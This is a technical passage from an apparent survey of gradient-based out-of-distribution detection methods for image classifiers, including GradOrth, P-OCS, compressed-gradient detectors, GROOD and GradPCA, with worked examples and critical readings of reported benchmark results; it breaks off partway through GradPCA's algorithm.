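The energy covariance gives most weight to confident inputs and the Fisher information to uncertain ones, so their leading directions can differ. For the confident prediction $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, the trace of $pp^{\top}$, which weights the energy covariance, is 0.96, and the trace of $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, which weights the Fisher information, is 0.04. For the uncertain prediction $(0.40, 0.30, 0.30)$, the traces are 0.34 and 0.66. The Hessian's ten large eigenvalues make it plausible that the energy covariance also has ten, but do not guarantee it.

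A second Fisher information fits the energy better. Wu and colleagues treat the energy as defining a probability density over images, with low energy meaning high density. If ID images followed that density, the centred covariance of the energy gradients would be exactly its Fisher information. But ordinary classifier training fits only the labels, so it gives no reason to expect ID images to follow that density.

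### Three ways to find the leading directions

**Power iteration** finds the leading eigenvector of the large matrix without storing the matrix. Each multiplication by the matrix scales a vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so repeated multiplication turns the vector towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the example with eigenvalues 18 and 8, the vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(18,8)$, then $(324,64)$, then $(5832,512)$. After three rounds, the first component is more than 11 times the second. Convergence is slower when neighbouring eigenvalues are close.

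To find $K$ directions, Wu and colleagues start from $K$ random vectors and repeat three steps:

1. Multiply the vectors by $F^{\top}$, which gives one number per sample and direction.
2. Multiply the result by $F$, which gives $K$ vectors in parameter space again.
3. Make these vectors perpendicular to one another, since they would otherwise all turn towards the same eigenvector.

Automatic differentiation can compute both products batch by batch, without storing the full matrix of gradients in memory. Each direction takes about as much compute as an ordinary forward or backward pass. The $K$ vectors must be kept in memory, which takes about 9 GB for 200 directions of a ResNet18. Extracting these directions from CIFAR-10 took 14 hours on four graphics cards.

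**The dual matrix of a batch** uses the equality of the two spectra. One computes the gradients for a batch of samples, forms their matrix of inner products, finds its eigenvectors and converts each into a direction with $u = Fv/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The result is exact for the batch, but 1,000 samples yield at most 1,000 directions, and the method misses any variation found only in other samples. Gradients over the whole network also take a lot of memory, about 45 GB for 1,000 samples on ResNet18. For a single linear layer, each inner product is $(\delta\cdot\delta')(a\cdot a')$, so one can compute the matrix from error signals and activations without forming any gradients.

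Using **class means** reduces the problem the most. This method makes one pass through the labelled training data, keeping a running average of the gradients for each class, then subtracts the overall mean and finds the eigenvectors of a $C$-by-$C$ matrix. Using only the final layer's gradients, Seleznova and colleagues needed about 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 90 minutes for ImageNet. Wu and colleagues used gradients for the whole network and needed about 22 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 14 hours for power iteration.

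The memory for class means grows with the square of the number of classes, which determines both the number of mean vectors and the length of each. In a final layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 classes, each gradient has 2.05 million entries, so the class means take about 8 GB. With the same number of inputs, they take 82 MB for CIFAR-100 and 0.8 MB for CIFAR-10. (Seleznova and colleagues give 7.8 MB for CIFAR-10, ten times what their own formula yields.) Storing class means of the gradient over all 25.56 million parameters of a ResNet50 would take about 100 GB for 1,000 classes.

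Using class means also reduces accuracy. Suppose the example has a third parameter and the four gradients are $(3,0,2)$, $(3,0,-2)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$. The class means are the same as before with an extra zero, $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$. The uncentred matrix $FF^{\top}$ now has eigenvalues 18, 8 and 8, but the class means have no component in the third direction, even though its eigenvalue is as large as the second's.

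The usual rule for choosing the number of directions is to keep enough eigenvectors to reach a fixed share of the sum of the eigenvalues. Seleznova and colleagues keep 99% by default. For the class-mean matrix, that is 99% of the variation between classes, and the rule doesn't limit how much variation within classes the subspace leaves out.

### How much of a gradient the subspace contains

Wu and colleagues tested class means as well as principal components on their ResNet18 CIFAR-10 classifier. For each subspace, the table gives the length of the gradient's component outside it divided by the gradient's full length, and the approximate share of squared length inside it, calculated from that ratio.

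| Subspace | Length left outside, training images | Squared length inside, training images | Squared length inside, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 class means | 0.657 | 57% | 54% |
| 10 principal components | 0.600 | 64% | 62% |
| 200 principal components | 0.079 | 99% | 99% |

Ten random directions among 11 million would contain about a millionth of the squared length, so these gradients are extremely concentrated. They are still far from rank ten. On training images, 43% of the squared length lies outside the span of the class means, and all of that is variation within classes, so the $\xi$ in the block formula is not a small correction for this network.

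Individual gradients also align only partly with their class mean. Their average cosine similarity to it was 0.59 on CIFAR-10 training images and 0.47 on test images. On ImageNet, the corresponding values were 0.51 and 0.45. Squaring 0.47 gives 0.22, so a typical CIFAR-10 test gradient has only about a fifth of its squared length along its class mean.

The ten class means are a good substitute for ten principal components. They contain 57%, compared with 64% for the components. They also span only nine dimensions, because the gradients are centred and CIFAR-10 has equally many images per class, which makes the means sum to zero. Wu and colleagues conclude from the similar errors that the class means agree with the leading principal components. That is likely, but two different subspaces can leave out similar amounts, so comparing the angles between them would be a more direct test.

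The same paper's figures for 200 components are harder to reconcile. An error of 0.079 implies that the components contain over 99% of the squared length, but an appendix gives their share of the total variance as about 90%. The figures may differ because the first counts every image equally, while the second gives more weight to long gradients. Both could be right if the subspace fits a few very long gradients badly.

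These percentages also describe rescaled gradients. After subtracting the mean, Wu and colleagues divide each entry by its standard deviation over the training data, so every parameter has variance 1. The eigenvectors are therefore those of the correlation matrix, and the variance of the raw gradients may be more or less concentrated in a few directions. If two uncorrelated parameters have variances 100 and 1, one direction has 99% of the variance before rescaling and half afterwards. Rescaling can also increase the concentration when several parameters vary together and an unrelated one has a larger variance. If two parameters with variance 1 always move together and a third, uncorrelated one has variance 2, the leading direction has half the variance before rescaling and two thirds afterwards.

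Rescaling also magnifies gradient entries that hardly vary on ID data, and it fails for entries that never vary, because their standard deviation is zero. This is probably why Wu and colleagues got so many infinite values on two other architectures, MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet121, where they dropped the step. In their class-mean method, Seleznova and colleagues build the subspace from unscaled gradients and, by default, from the final layer alone, so the 57% is not a measurement of that subspace.

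OOD gradients fitted the subspace much less well. With house numbers as the OOD data, the average error for the 200 components was 0.87, against 0.08 for CIFAR-10 test images. Only about 24% of the squared length of an OOD gradient lay inside the subspace, compared with 99% for ID gradients. Detectors can use this gap by compressing gradients into the subspace or by scoring the share inside it. However, the gap was measured on one network and one OOD dataset that looks quite unlike the training images.

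### The spectrum depends on the weight matrix

An inner product of gradients is a sum over parameters, so the NTK of a whole network is the sum of the NTKs of its weight matrices. A weight matrix with large gradients can dominate this sum, and the spectrum of its NTK may not resemble those of the others.

Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, compared such spectra within a 12-layer language model. They took 512 text sequences of 65,536 tokens each and computed one loss gradient per sequence for a chosen weight matrix. They then computed the singular values of the stacked gradients, whose squares are the eigenvalues of the uncentred dual matrix. In the last layer they looked at four matrices. The query matrix helps determine which earlier tokens attention reads from, and the value matrix determines what it reads. The other two write the results of the attention and feed-forward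 steps back into the model's running representation.

The four spectra differed in how concentrated they were and in how their tails fell off. The matrices also differed in how their effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the variation, changed during training. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after they are normalized to sum to 1. For eigenvalues 18 and 8 it is 1.85, slightly less than the 2 that equal eigenvalues would give. The paper reports that its conclusions about how architecture changes affect learning hold whichever matrix is used. A detector that keeps a fixed number of directions is more sensitive to the choice of matrix, because two hundred directions might cover nearly all the variation in one matrix and much less in another.

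The sample size also limits these spectra, since the covariance of 512 gradients has at most 512 nonzero eigenvalues. Each gradient comes from a loss averaged over 65,536 tokens, so variation from token to token within a text largely cancels before the analysis begins. A language model also has no short list of classes. Treating each possible next token as a class would require about 50,000 class means for this model, so the batch and power-iteration methods are more practical.

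## Projecting gradients onto the span of known activations: GradOrth

A linear layer's gradient is built from the activations that enter the layer, so ID activations give some information about the directions of ID gradients without any of those gradients being computed in advance. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) uses this by taking the same last-layer gradient as GradNorm but measuring only the part that lies in a subspace computed from ID activations.

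### The algorithm

1. Pick a few ID images per class at random, 10 for ImageNet and 5 for CIFAR. Run them through the network and store their features $h$ as the columns of a matrix $R$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $R = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the squared singular values in $\Sigma$ give the share of the features' squared length along each. Keep the smallest number of leading directions that hold 97% of the total, and call the matrix of these directions $S$.
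3. For a new input, compute the cross-entropy against a uniform target and its gradient $G$ with respect to the last layer's weights.
4. Project each row of $G$ onto the subspace and take the L2 norm of the result: $O(x) = \|G S S^{\top}\|$.

An input with a small projection is classified as OOD. The first two steps need only forward passes and are done once. The paper describes the target as a vector of ones. With softmax cross-entropy, the resulting gradient is the gradient for a uniform target times the number of classes, so every score is scaled by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change.

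Suppose a two-class network has two-dimensional features, and the stored ones are $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$. Then

$$RR^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 24 \\ 24 & 25 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 49 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. The first direction holds 98% of the squared length, so the 97% rule keeps it alone. The table scores four new inputs. The error signal is $\delta = p - (0.5, 0.5)$, and since $G = \delta h^{\top}$, the score is the length of $\delta$ times the length of the part of $h$ along $(1,1)$.

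| Feature | Prediction | Gradient length | Score | Score ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (0.90, 0.10) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| (4, 0) | (0.90, 0.10) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| (7, 1) | (0.90, 0.10) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| (4, 4) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The score works as intended for the second input. Its gradient lies partly outside the subspace, and it scores half as much as the first. The third input's gradient also lies partly outside, but it is longer, which cancels the reduction in score. The fourth input's gradient lies entirely inside the subspace, yet it gets the lowest score because the network's class prediction is uncertain.

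The score is the length of the projection, so it depends on both the gradient's angle to the subspace and the gradient's size. Behpour and colleagues illustrate the method with the angle alone and treat a small projection as equivalent to a large perpendicular part. The two are equivalent only when comparing gradients of equal length. GradPCA's score, the ratio in the last column, would rank the fourth input equal to the first.

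GradOrth does not subtract the mean feature, and in this example that choice determines which direction is kept. The mean is $(3.5, 3.5)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, which both lie along $(1,-1)$, the direction that the uncentred version discards.

### Why activations might stand in for gradients

The argument for using activations starts from the gradient of a linear layer, which is an outer product $\delta x^{\top}$, so each of its rows is a multiple of the layer's input $x$. Summing over a batch gives $\delta_1x_1^{\top} + \dots + \delta_nx_n^{\top}$, whose rows are linear combinations of the $n$ inputs. In a convolutional layer, each filter's gradient is likewise a linear combination of the input patches to which the filter is applied.

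Gradient descent therefore moves a layer's weights only along directions present in the layer's training inputs. An input whose feature vector points outside their span would require a change that training never made, so it is reasonable to call that input unfamiliar. The argument is loose, though, because the features change while the earlier layers train, and GradOrth records only the final ones. The 10,000 ImageNet features can also easily span all 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's feature space, in which case the span excludes nothing. GradOrth can then be selective only by discarding the weakest directions, and the span argument doesn't justify discarding a direction that training used a little.

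Seleznova and colleagues object to the subspace itself. They see no formal reason why the principal directions of activations should match meaningful directions in gradient space, whereas the NTK is guaranteed to share its spectrum with the gradient covariance. The outer-product form shows how far this objection reaches. The uncentred covariance of the last-layer gradients is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\otimes hh^{\top}\big].$$

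In a classifier, error signals and features are far from independent, because the class largely determines both. If they were independent, the second moment of the gradients would factor into $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]$, and each principal direction of the gradients would pair one direction of the errors with one of the activations. The activation directions GradOrth uses would then match the input side of these pairs exactly.

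Even so, GradOrth's subspace will usually contain the ID gradients. With a uniform target, confident predictions all give error signals of nearly the same length, so directions that capture 97% of the features' squared length also capture about 97% of the gradients'. The objection is right that the subspace is too big. It restricts the rows of $G$ but not the error signals, so $k$ activation directions and $C$ classes give $kC$ gradient directions.

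For example, suppose a three-class network has two stored features, $(1,0)$ from the first class and $(0,1)$ from the second, both classified with near certainty. The ID gradients span two dimensions, but GradOrth keeps both feature directions, so its subspace contains every possible gradient. If a new input has feature $(3,4)$ and is confidently predicted to be in the second class, GradOrth counts its whole gradient as inside. Only 73% of the gradient's squared length lies in the span of the two ID gradients, because part of it combines the first class's feature with the second class's error. A method that uses the gradients' own principal directions can detect this mismatch, but GradOrth can't.

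Seleznova and colleagues also argue that GradOrth scales badly to many classes because it requires large batches. This is less convincing for the last layer, where the 10,000 stored ImageNet features take up about 82 MB, a hundredth of the memory required for GradPCA's class means.

### The results of 2023

Behpour and colleagues compared GradOrth with methods that were strong at the time, including ASH, ReAct (which clips unusually large activations) and DICE (which removes less important weights from the last layer). The table gives average FPR95 over four OOD datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR. It also includes two variants of GradOrth, one that averages the projection norms of all layers and one that omits the singular value decomposition and so keeps every direction.

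| ID data and network | GradOrth | Best other method | GradOrth, all layers | GradOrth, every direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 18.9% | 22.7% (ASH) | 20.4% | 32.7% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 27.6% | 31.6% (DICE with ReAct) | 29.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 12.0% | 15.1% (ASH) | 13.2% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 33.4% | 41.4% (ASH) | 34.8% | 41.4% |

(The paper's main tables print averages of 18.57% for ResNet-50 and 12.34% for CIFAR-10, but the figures for the individual datasets average to 18.88% and 12.01%.)

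The AUROC gains were smaller. On ResNet-50, GradOrth averaged 95.9% against 95.1% for the best version of ASH, and on CIFAR-10 it averaged 97.0% against 96.6%.

GradOrth's largest lead, an average of 8 points of FPR95 on CIFAR-100, comes mostly from one dataset. On the scene photographs of Places365, its FPR95 was 48.6% and ASH's was 85.9%, which accounts for more than three quarters of the lead. GradNorm and ExGrad also did well there, at 57.1% and 53.5%, while every activation-based method was between 77% and 93%. Gradients may help on these images, but Behpour and colleagues ran the gradient methods themselves and took most of the other figures from earlier papers, so a difference in the trained network or the sample of photographs could produce the same pattern. On two other datasets, the Mahalanobis score had a much lower FPR95 than GradOrth, with 23.1% against 48.1% on resized LSUN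 scenes and 31.4% against 42.7% on iSUN.

GradOrth had mixed results on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its AUROC was 94.1% on a DenseNet and 90.3% on a ResNet, compared with 90.2% and 88.2% for the best competitor. With the datasets swapped, it scored 77.5% on the DenseNet and 76.9% on the ResNet, the latter slightly below the 77.1% for maximum softmax probability. In the swapped setting, it detected only about a fifth of the OOD images at the usual threshold.

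A further experiment tested new classes and new styles separately. The team trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, which shows the same kinds in several styles. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID photographs, GradOrth rejected 17.8% of photographs of unknown objects, 40.3% of sketches of known objects and 80.6% of quick line drawings of known objects. The score thus responded more to an unfamiliar style than to an unfamiliar object. The OpenOOD benchmark defines OOD by label, so under its definition rejecting a sketch of a known object is a false alarm.

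### Which parts of the method matter

Discarding weak directions matters most, lowering FPR95 by 14 points on ResNet-50. The version that keeps every direction had an FPR95 of 32.7%, compared with 40.3% for GradNorm on the same network. If the 10,000 features span the whole feature space and the projection is an ordinary one, that version is the L2 norm of GradNorm's gradient, whereas GradNorm uses the L1 norm. Changing the norm would then account for over a third of GradOrth's advantage over GradNorm. That would be odd, since the GradNorm experiments found L1 better than L2 on the same four OOD datasets with a different network.

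Of the six norms tested with GradOrth, L2 performed best on all four ImageNet OOD datasets, and the L∞ norm, which uses only the largest entry, performed worst. L2 is the natural choice for a projection because it measures geometric length.

The exact threshold hardly matters between 80% and 97%. On CIFAR-100, keeping 80%, 90% or 97% of the squared length gave FPR95 values of 33.5%, 33.4% and 33.4%. Keeping all of it gave 41.4%, so FPR95 rises by 8 points somewhere between 97% and 100%. ID features have very small components along the directions added in that range, and a moderate OOD component along them would raise an OOD input's score towards ID levels. Testing thresholds between 97% and 100% would show whether the rise is gradual.

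The number of stored images matters just as little. Going from 10 to 30 per class on ImageNet left FPR95 at 18.9%, and going from 5 to 40 on CIFAR-100 lowered it from 33.4% to 32.9%. Each figure averages five random selections of images, with a standard deviation of at most about 1.3 points on any ImageNet OOD dataset. Reimplementing the method is a bigger risk than drawing an unlucky sample. Seleznova and colleagues found no official code and rebuilt the method from its description, and their version's results varied widely between networks.

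### Perturbing the directions that GradOrth discards

In the two-dimensional example, the features $(4,4)$ and $(7,1)$ received the same score, although only the second has a component outside the subspace. A detector could use that component instead. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) do this with P-OCS, which uses features without gradients, in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

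P-OCS subtracts the mean ID feature, runs PCA, and splits the feature space into the principal subspace and its orthogonal complement, which contains every direction perpendicular to it. For a new input with centred feature $z$, the method leaves the principal part alone and multiplies the coordinates of the other part, $r = U_{\perp}^{\top}z$, by a random matrix

$$A = \big[(1-\varepsilon)I + \varepsilon Q\big]D,$$

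where $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, $D$ a random diagonal scaling and $\varepsilon$ a number between 0 and 1. The score is the distance that the feature moves, added up if one repeats the step with fresh random matrices. A large distance means OOD.

After one step the distance is $\|(A-I)r\|$. If all the entries of $D$ follow the same distribution and $Q$ is independent of them and uniformly random, the squared distance averages to a constant times $\|r\|^2$ over the random draws. On average, then, P-OCS ranks inputs by the length of the part outside the principal subspace, which is the classical PCA score, with added noise from the random draws. A gain over classical PCA would need some other explanation, and the experiments don't test for one. The baselines are ReAct combined with the energy score, the Mahalanobis score or maximum softmax probability, and don't include GradOrth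 or a plain PCA residual.

On skin disease images with a ConvNeXt network, P-OCS reached an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% after one step, and two or three steps changed nothing. Because the first step was already perfect, this test can't show whether further steps would help on harder data. The row for zero steps lists an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04%. With zero steps, the formula gives every input a score of zero, which means an AUROC of 50%, so this row must use some other score. Its two figures are also incompatible. If 42% of OOD inputs pass a threshold that 5% of ID inputs fail, at least 2.1% of ID-OOD pairs are in the wrong order, and AUROC cannot exceed 97.9%.

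Performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. Features from four earlier stages of the ConvNeXt gave AUROCs between 64% and 88% and an FPR95 above 98%, compared with the perfect result from the feature that enters the classifier. Huang, Deng and colleagues report that P-OCS beat all three baselines on both a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt with ImageNet as ID data and scenes, plants and animals, and textures as OOD data. They show those results only as bar charts.

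## Compressing gradients and scoring them like features

Wu and colleagues project each gradient onto a subspace, as GradOrth does, but keep the projection's coordinates instead of only its length. These coordinates form a short vector, which they give to an existing detector in place of the feature $h$. They expect this to work because the compressed gradients of in-distribution inputs, like their features, cluster by class and lie apart from those of OOD inputs. The results date from 2023, and they published the method in a journal in December 2024.

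### From a gradient to a short vector

1. Differentiate the energy with respect to all the network's parameters.
2. Subtract the mean training gradient and rescale each entry.
3. Take the inner product of the result with each of $K$ stored directions.

For most CIFAR-10 networks, the directions are 200 principal components. For ImageNet, they are the average gradients of the 1,000 classes, so each coordinate is the inner product of the input's gradient with one class's average gradient. Computing the vector takes about 0.7 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent on the backward pass.

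The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can be computed directly from this vector. Maximum softmax probability and the energy score require logits, so Wu and colleagues train a small network to produce them. It rescales each coordinate with batch normalization, then applies one linear layer. For ImageNet, they trained it for three epochs on 50,000 labelled images. With gradients from a ResNet-50, it classified 74.2% of test images correctly, close to the ResNet-50's 76.1%, so the compressed gradient retains most of the information about the class.

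ReAct and BATS, a similar method that limits activations to a typical range, need the same small network and must clip only some of the coordinates. Clipping every coordinate gave worse results than clipping none. Wu and colleagues noticed that OOD inputs had unusually large values only in the later coordinates, so on ImageNet they clip just the last 50 of the 1,000. This makes sense for principal components, which are ordered from strongest to weakest, but class means have no such order, and the paper doesn't describe sorting them. If the coordinates follow the class numbering, the rule clips only the responses to the last 50 classes.

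### Results on ImageNet

The table gives averages for a ResNet-50 over the same four OOD datasets used in the GradNorm experiments. The last two columns leave out Places, one of the two scene datasets.

| Score | FPR95, features | FPR95, gradients | AUROC, features | AUROC, gradients | FPR95 without Places, features | FPR95 without Places, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 64.8% | 32.4% | 82.8% | 91.9% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
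| Energy | 57.5% | 27.9% | 87.1% | 93.1% | 54.8% | 37.2% |
| ReAct | 30.7% | 23.0% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 29.8% | 30.7% |
| BATS | 57.6% | 23.4% | 87.0% | 95.4% | 54.9% | 31.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.5% | 87.3% | 64.1% | 49.3% | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.3% | 43.4% | 85.3% | 87.6% | 49.6% | 46.9% |

Summing the ReAct scores from the features and the gradients gave the best result, an FPR95 of 19.55% and an AUROC of 96.12%. The FPR95 was 11 points lower than that of ReAct on features alone, the strongest method in the comparison that used no gradients.

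Much of the improvement comes from Places, where all four scores that use the small network had an FPR95 of exactly 0%. This is suspicious because SUN also consists of scenes, yet the energy score on gradients had an FPR95 of 67.5% there. With features, the two datasets were about equally hard (58.3% for SUN and 65.4% for Places), and they were also similar with gradients from another network, MobileNet-v2 (60.8% and 66.7%). Wu and colleagues conclude that ImageNet and Places differ greatly in gradient space, and illustrate this with one image from each. A difference in how they prepared the image files for that run could also produce the 0%. Without Places, ReAct does slightly better on features than on gradients.

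The other three networks had no such perfect scores, but gradients still did better overall. The best FPR95 was 43.2% with gradients and 50.1% with features on MobileNet-v2, 38.0% and 43.5% on DenseNet121, and 23.8% and 29.2% on a vision transformer.

### How much comes from the trained layer

Four of the six scores in the table use a newly trained layer when they run on gradients and the network's original last layer when they run on features. For these scores, any difference between the gradient and feature results therefore combines the effects of the gradients and the new layer. Wu and colleagues did not train the same small network on features, which would have separated the two effects.

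Results for the energy score suggest that neither effect is reliably large. Switching to gradients lowered its FPR95 by 30 points on the ResNet-50, but by only 4 on MobileNet-v2 and 2 on the vision transformer, and made no real difference on DenseNet121. The 34-point gain for BATS is weak evidence, because the feature version barely clipped anything. Its averages match those of the plain energy score to two decimals on MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet121, and almost do on the ResNet-50.

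The nearest-neighbour comparison is cleaner because it uses no trained layer. On the ResNet-50, gradients lowered FPR95 by 13 points, but most of that reduction again came from Places. Without Places, FPR95 fell by less than 3 points and AUROC worsened from 87.8% to 85.1%.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is better. Wu and colleagues used nearest neighbours as their main score there, and gradients beat features on all four networks. FPR95 fell from 27.6% to 21.6% on a ResNet18 and from 56.4% to 36.8% on MobileNet-v2, but by less than 2 points on the other two. The gain over the best feature-based or output-based method on each network was under one point except on MobileNet-v2. With CIFAR-100 as near OOD data for the ResNet18, the AUROC was 91.5%, against 91.2% for the best competitor. Seleznova and colleagues later re-ran the method on a CIFAR-100 classifier and got an average AUROC of 87.9%.

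The choice of directions matters more than these margins. The comparison below uses nearest neighbours on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18.

| Input to the nearest-neighbour score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 200 principal components | 21.6% | 96.3% |
| Features | 27.6% | 95.8% |
| Gradients, 10 principal components | 36.1% | 94.9% |
| Gradients, 10 class means | 39.1% | 94.6% |

Ten directions are too few for gradients to compete with features here. Performance generally improved with more directions, until FPR95 rose slightly between 230 and 250. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping just enough directions to cover the variance of ID gradients. Further directions capture little from ID gradients but a lot from OOD gradients, and Wu and colleagues expect the two groups to be easier to separate without them. Some other detectors score the part of a gradient outside the principal subspace,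 which this method discards.

To explain why compression helps, Wu and colleagues scaled gradients to length one and measured the distance to the nearest training gradient. Compression cut the average distance from 1.32 to 0.49 for ID test images, but only from 1.87 to 1.84 for OOD images. These numbers are hard to believe. The 200 components hold about 99% of an ID gradient's squared length, so removing the rest can't shorten distances by that much. The OOD distances are also too large. Centred training gradients average to zero, so at least one lies within 90 degrees of any vector, and at length one the distance between them is at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Wu and colleagues may have reported squared distances, which would explain the OOD figures but not the drop for ID images.

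### Why the Mahalanobis score failed

On the compressed ResNet-50 gradients, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 49.3%, about the same as guessing. Wu and colleagues do not explain this result and did not try the score on their other ImageNet networks. The score was already weak on features, at 64.1%, so using gradients accounts for only part of its poor performance.

The compressed vectors did contain useful information, since the energy score used them to separate ID inputs from Places perfectly. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 37.9% on the same task, worse than chance, so the fault must lie in how it measures distance. It scales distances by the spread of the ID data, which gives the most weight to directions in which these data hardly vary.

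Class means produce at least one such direction. ImageNet's centred class means, like CIFAR-10's, sum to nearly zero, so the 1,000 coordinates of every compressed gradient also sum to nearly zero, whether the input is ID or OOD. Dividing by the tiny variance of that sum can make rounding errors and other meaningless differences dominate the score. Dropping that direction before computing the distance would test this explanation.

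Differences in vector length may also contribute. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that variation in feature length harms Mahalanobis detectors. Two vision transformers of similar accuracy had FPR95 values of 58.2% and 31.3% with the Mahalanobis score on the same OOD dataset. That evidence is about features, not gradients, but the nearest-neighbour method, which rescales every vector to length one, did far better than the Mahalanobis score on the same compressed gradients.

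### A gradient distribution for each class

The Mahalanobis score can work on gradients in another setting. In *Gradient-based Novelty Detection Boosted by Self-supervised Binary Classification*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) use the cross-entropy loss and only the last layer before the classifier, without projecting onto principal components. They compute the mean gradient $\mu_c$ of each class from correctly labelled training images, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. A new input $x$ with assumed label $c$ then gets the score

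$$M(x) = (g_c(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(g_c(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the gradient of the loss for that label. A large score means OOD.

When the label was the network's own prediction, the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network was between 90% and 92% on three far OOD datasets and 86.0% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier methods reached at least 99.5% on the far sets and 93.4% on CIFAR-100. To close this gap, Sun and colleagues instead label suspected OOD inputs with the class that the network considers least likely for them on average. This raised the AUROC above 99.9% on the far sets and to 98.0% on CIFAR-100.

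The higher figures come mostly from a separate binary classifier, which decides which images are paired with a very unlikely label, rather than from the gradients. Almost any image, including an ID image, has a large loss gradient when paired with such a label. The classifier trains on the images with the highest and lowest gradient scores in the incoming stream of ID and OOD images.

The binary classifier also benefits from test batches that contain only ID or only OOD images, because batch normalization makes the difference between such batches easier to see. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, AUROC fell from 98.0% for batches of 128 to 93.5% for batches of 32 and 84.8% for batches of 8. The last figure is below the 86.0% that the method achieved with predicted labels alone. A detector that must classify single images from a mixed stream can't use such batches, so the results with predicted labels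 are the fairer measure of how well these gradients detect OOD inputs.

### GROOD: the gradient of an artificial prototype

*GROOD* (El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) starts with class prototypes, each the average feature $h$ of a class, and adds one more prototype to represent OOD inputs. It then differentiates with respect to this added prototype.

1. Compute the prototype of each class from the training data.
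2. Create artificial OOD features. For each training image, take the activations after the network's first block and mix them half and half with the average activations of the second most likely class. Then run the rest of the network.
3. Discard the artificial features closest to a class prototype and average the others to obtain the OOD prototype $q$.
4. For a new input, use the negative distances from $h$ to all $C+1$ prototypes as logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities, including a probability $p_{\text{ood}}$ for the OOD prototype.
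5. Differentiate the cross-entropy loss for an ID label with respect to $q$.
6. Score the input by the distance from this gradient to the nearest gradient of a training image. A large distance means OOD.

The fifth step needs no backpropagation, because the gradient has a simple formula:

$$\nabla_q \mathcal{L} = p_{\text{ood}}\,\frac{h-q}{\|h-q\|}.$$

GROOD's gradient has a length equal to the OOD probability and points from the OOD prototype to the feature. Its formula is the same for every ID label, so the missing label doesn't matter. Because the formula contains only features and prototypes, GROOD is in practice an activation-based detector that runs a nearest-neighbour search on transformed features.

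For example, suppose the class prototypes are $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ and the OOD prototype is $(0,0)$. The feature $(4,0)$ lies on a class prototype and has the gradient $(0.018, 0)$. The feature $(1,0)$ is close to the OOD prototype and has the gradient $(0.85, 0)$, so the two are easy to tell apart. But the feature $(8,0)$, which lies far beyond the class prototype, also has the gradient $(0.018, 0)$. A nearest-neighbour search on the unscaled features would distinguish $(8,0)$ from $(4,0)$, but GROOD does not.

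The table shows AUROC for ImageNet on a ResNet-50, using the OpenOOD benchmark. Neural Collapse Inspired detection (NCI) is an activation-based method that uses the clustering of features around class means.

| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| GROOD | 78.9% | 94.8% |
| NCI | 78.6% | 95.5% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.1% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 90.3% |
| Nearest neighbours on features | 71.1% | 90.2% |

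GROOD ranks first on near OOD data by a small margin and third on far OOD data, although the paper's text describes its far OOD score as the best. It beats plain nearest neighbours by a substantial margin on ImageNet but by less than one point on CIFAR-10. On a vision transformer, GROOD scored 76.5% on near and 90.8% on far OOD data, while ASH fell to 53.2% and 51.6%. Nearest neighbours on features did almost as well as GROOD there, at 74.1% and 90.6%.

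The position of the OOD prototype has a large effect on the scores. When El Araby and colleagues replaced the artificial features with the average of the class prototypes, the ImageNet scores fell to 71.3% for near and 82.2% for far OOD data. A prototype made from 100 corrupted CIFAR-100 images raised the near OOD score to 83.5%. When the prototype was made from 100 images of the OOD dataset being tested, the scores reached 91.0% and 97.9%, but this requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

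## GradPCA: the share of a gradient inside the class-mean subspace

GradPCA scores an input by the fraction of its gradient's length that lies inside the class-mean subspace. GradOrth instead uses the length of the projected gradient, and Wu and colleagues pass the projection's coordinates to another detector. Seleznova and colleagues presented GradPCA at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, with theorems about when a low score proves that an input is OOD.

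### The algorithm

The preparation needs labelled ID data and happens once.

1. Compute the gradient of one chosen output for each ID image and average the gradients within each class. This gives $C$ class means, $g^1,\dots,g^C$.
2. Subtract the global mean $\bar g$ from each class mean. The results are the columns of a matrix $\bar G$ with one row per parameter.
3. Find the eigenvectors $v_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the $C$-by-$C$ matrix $\bar G^{\top}\bar G$.
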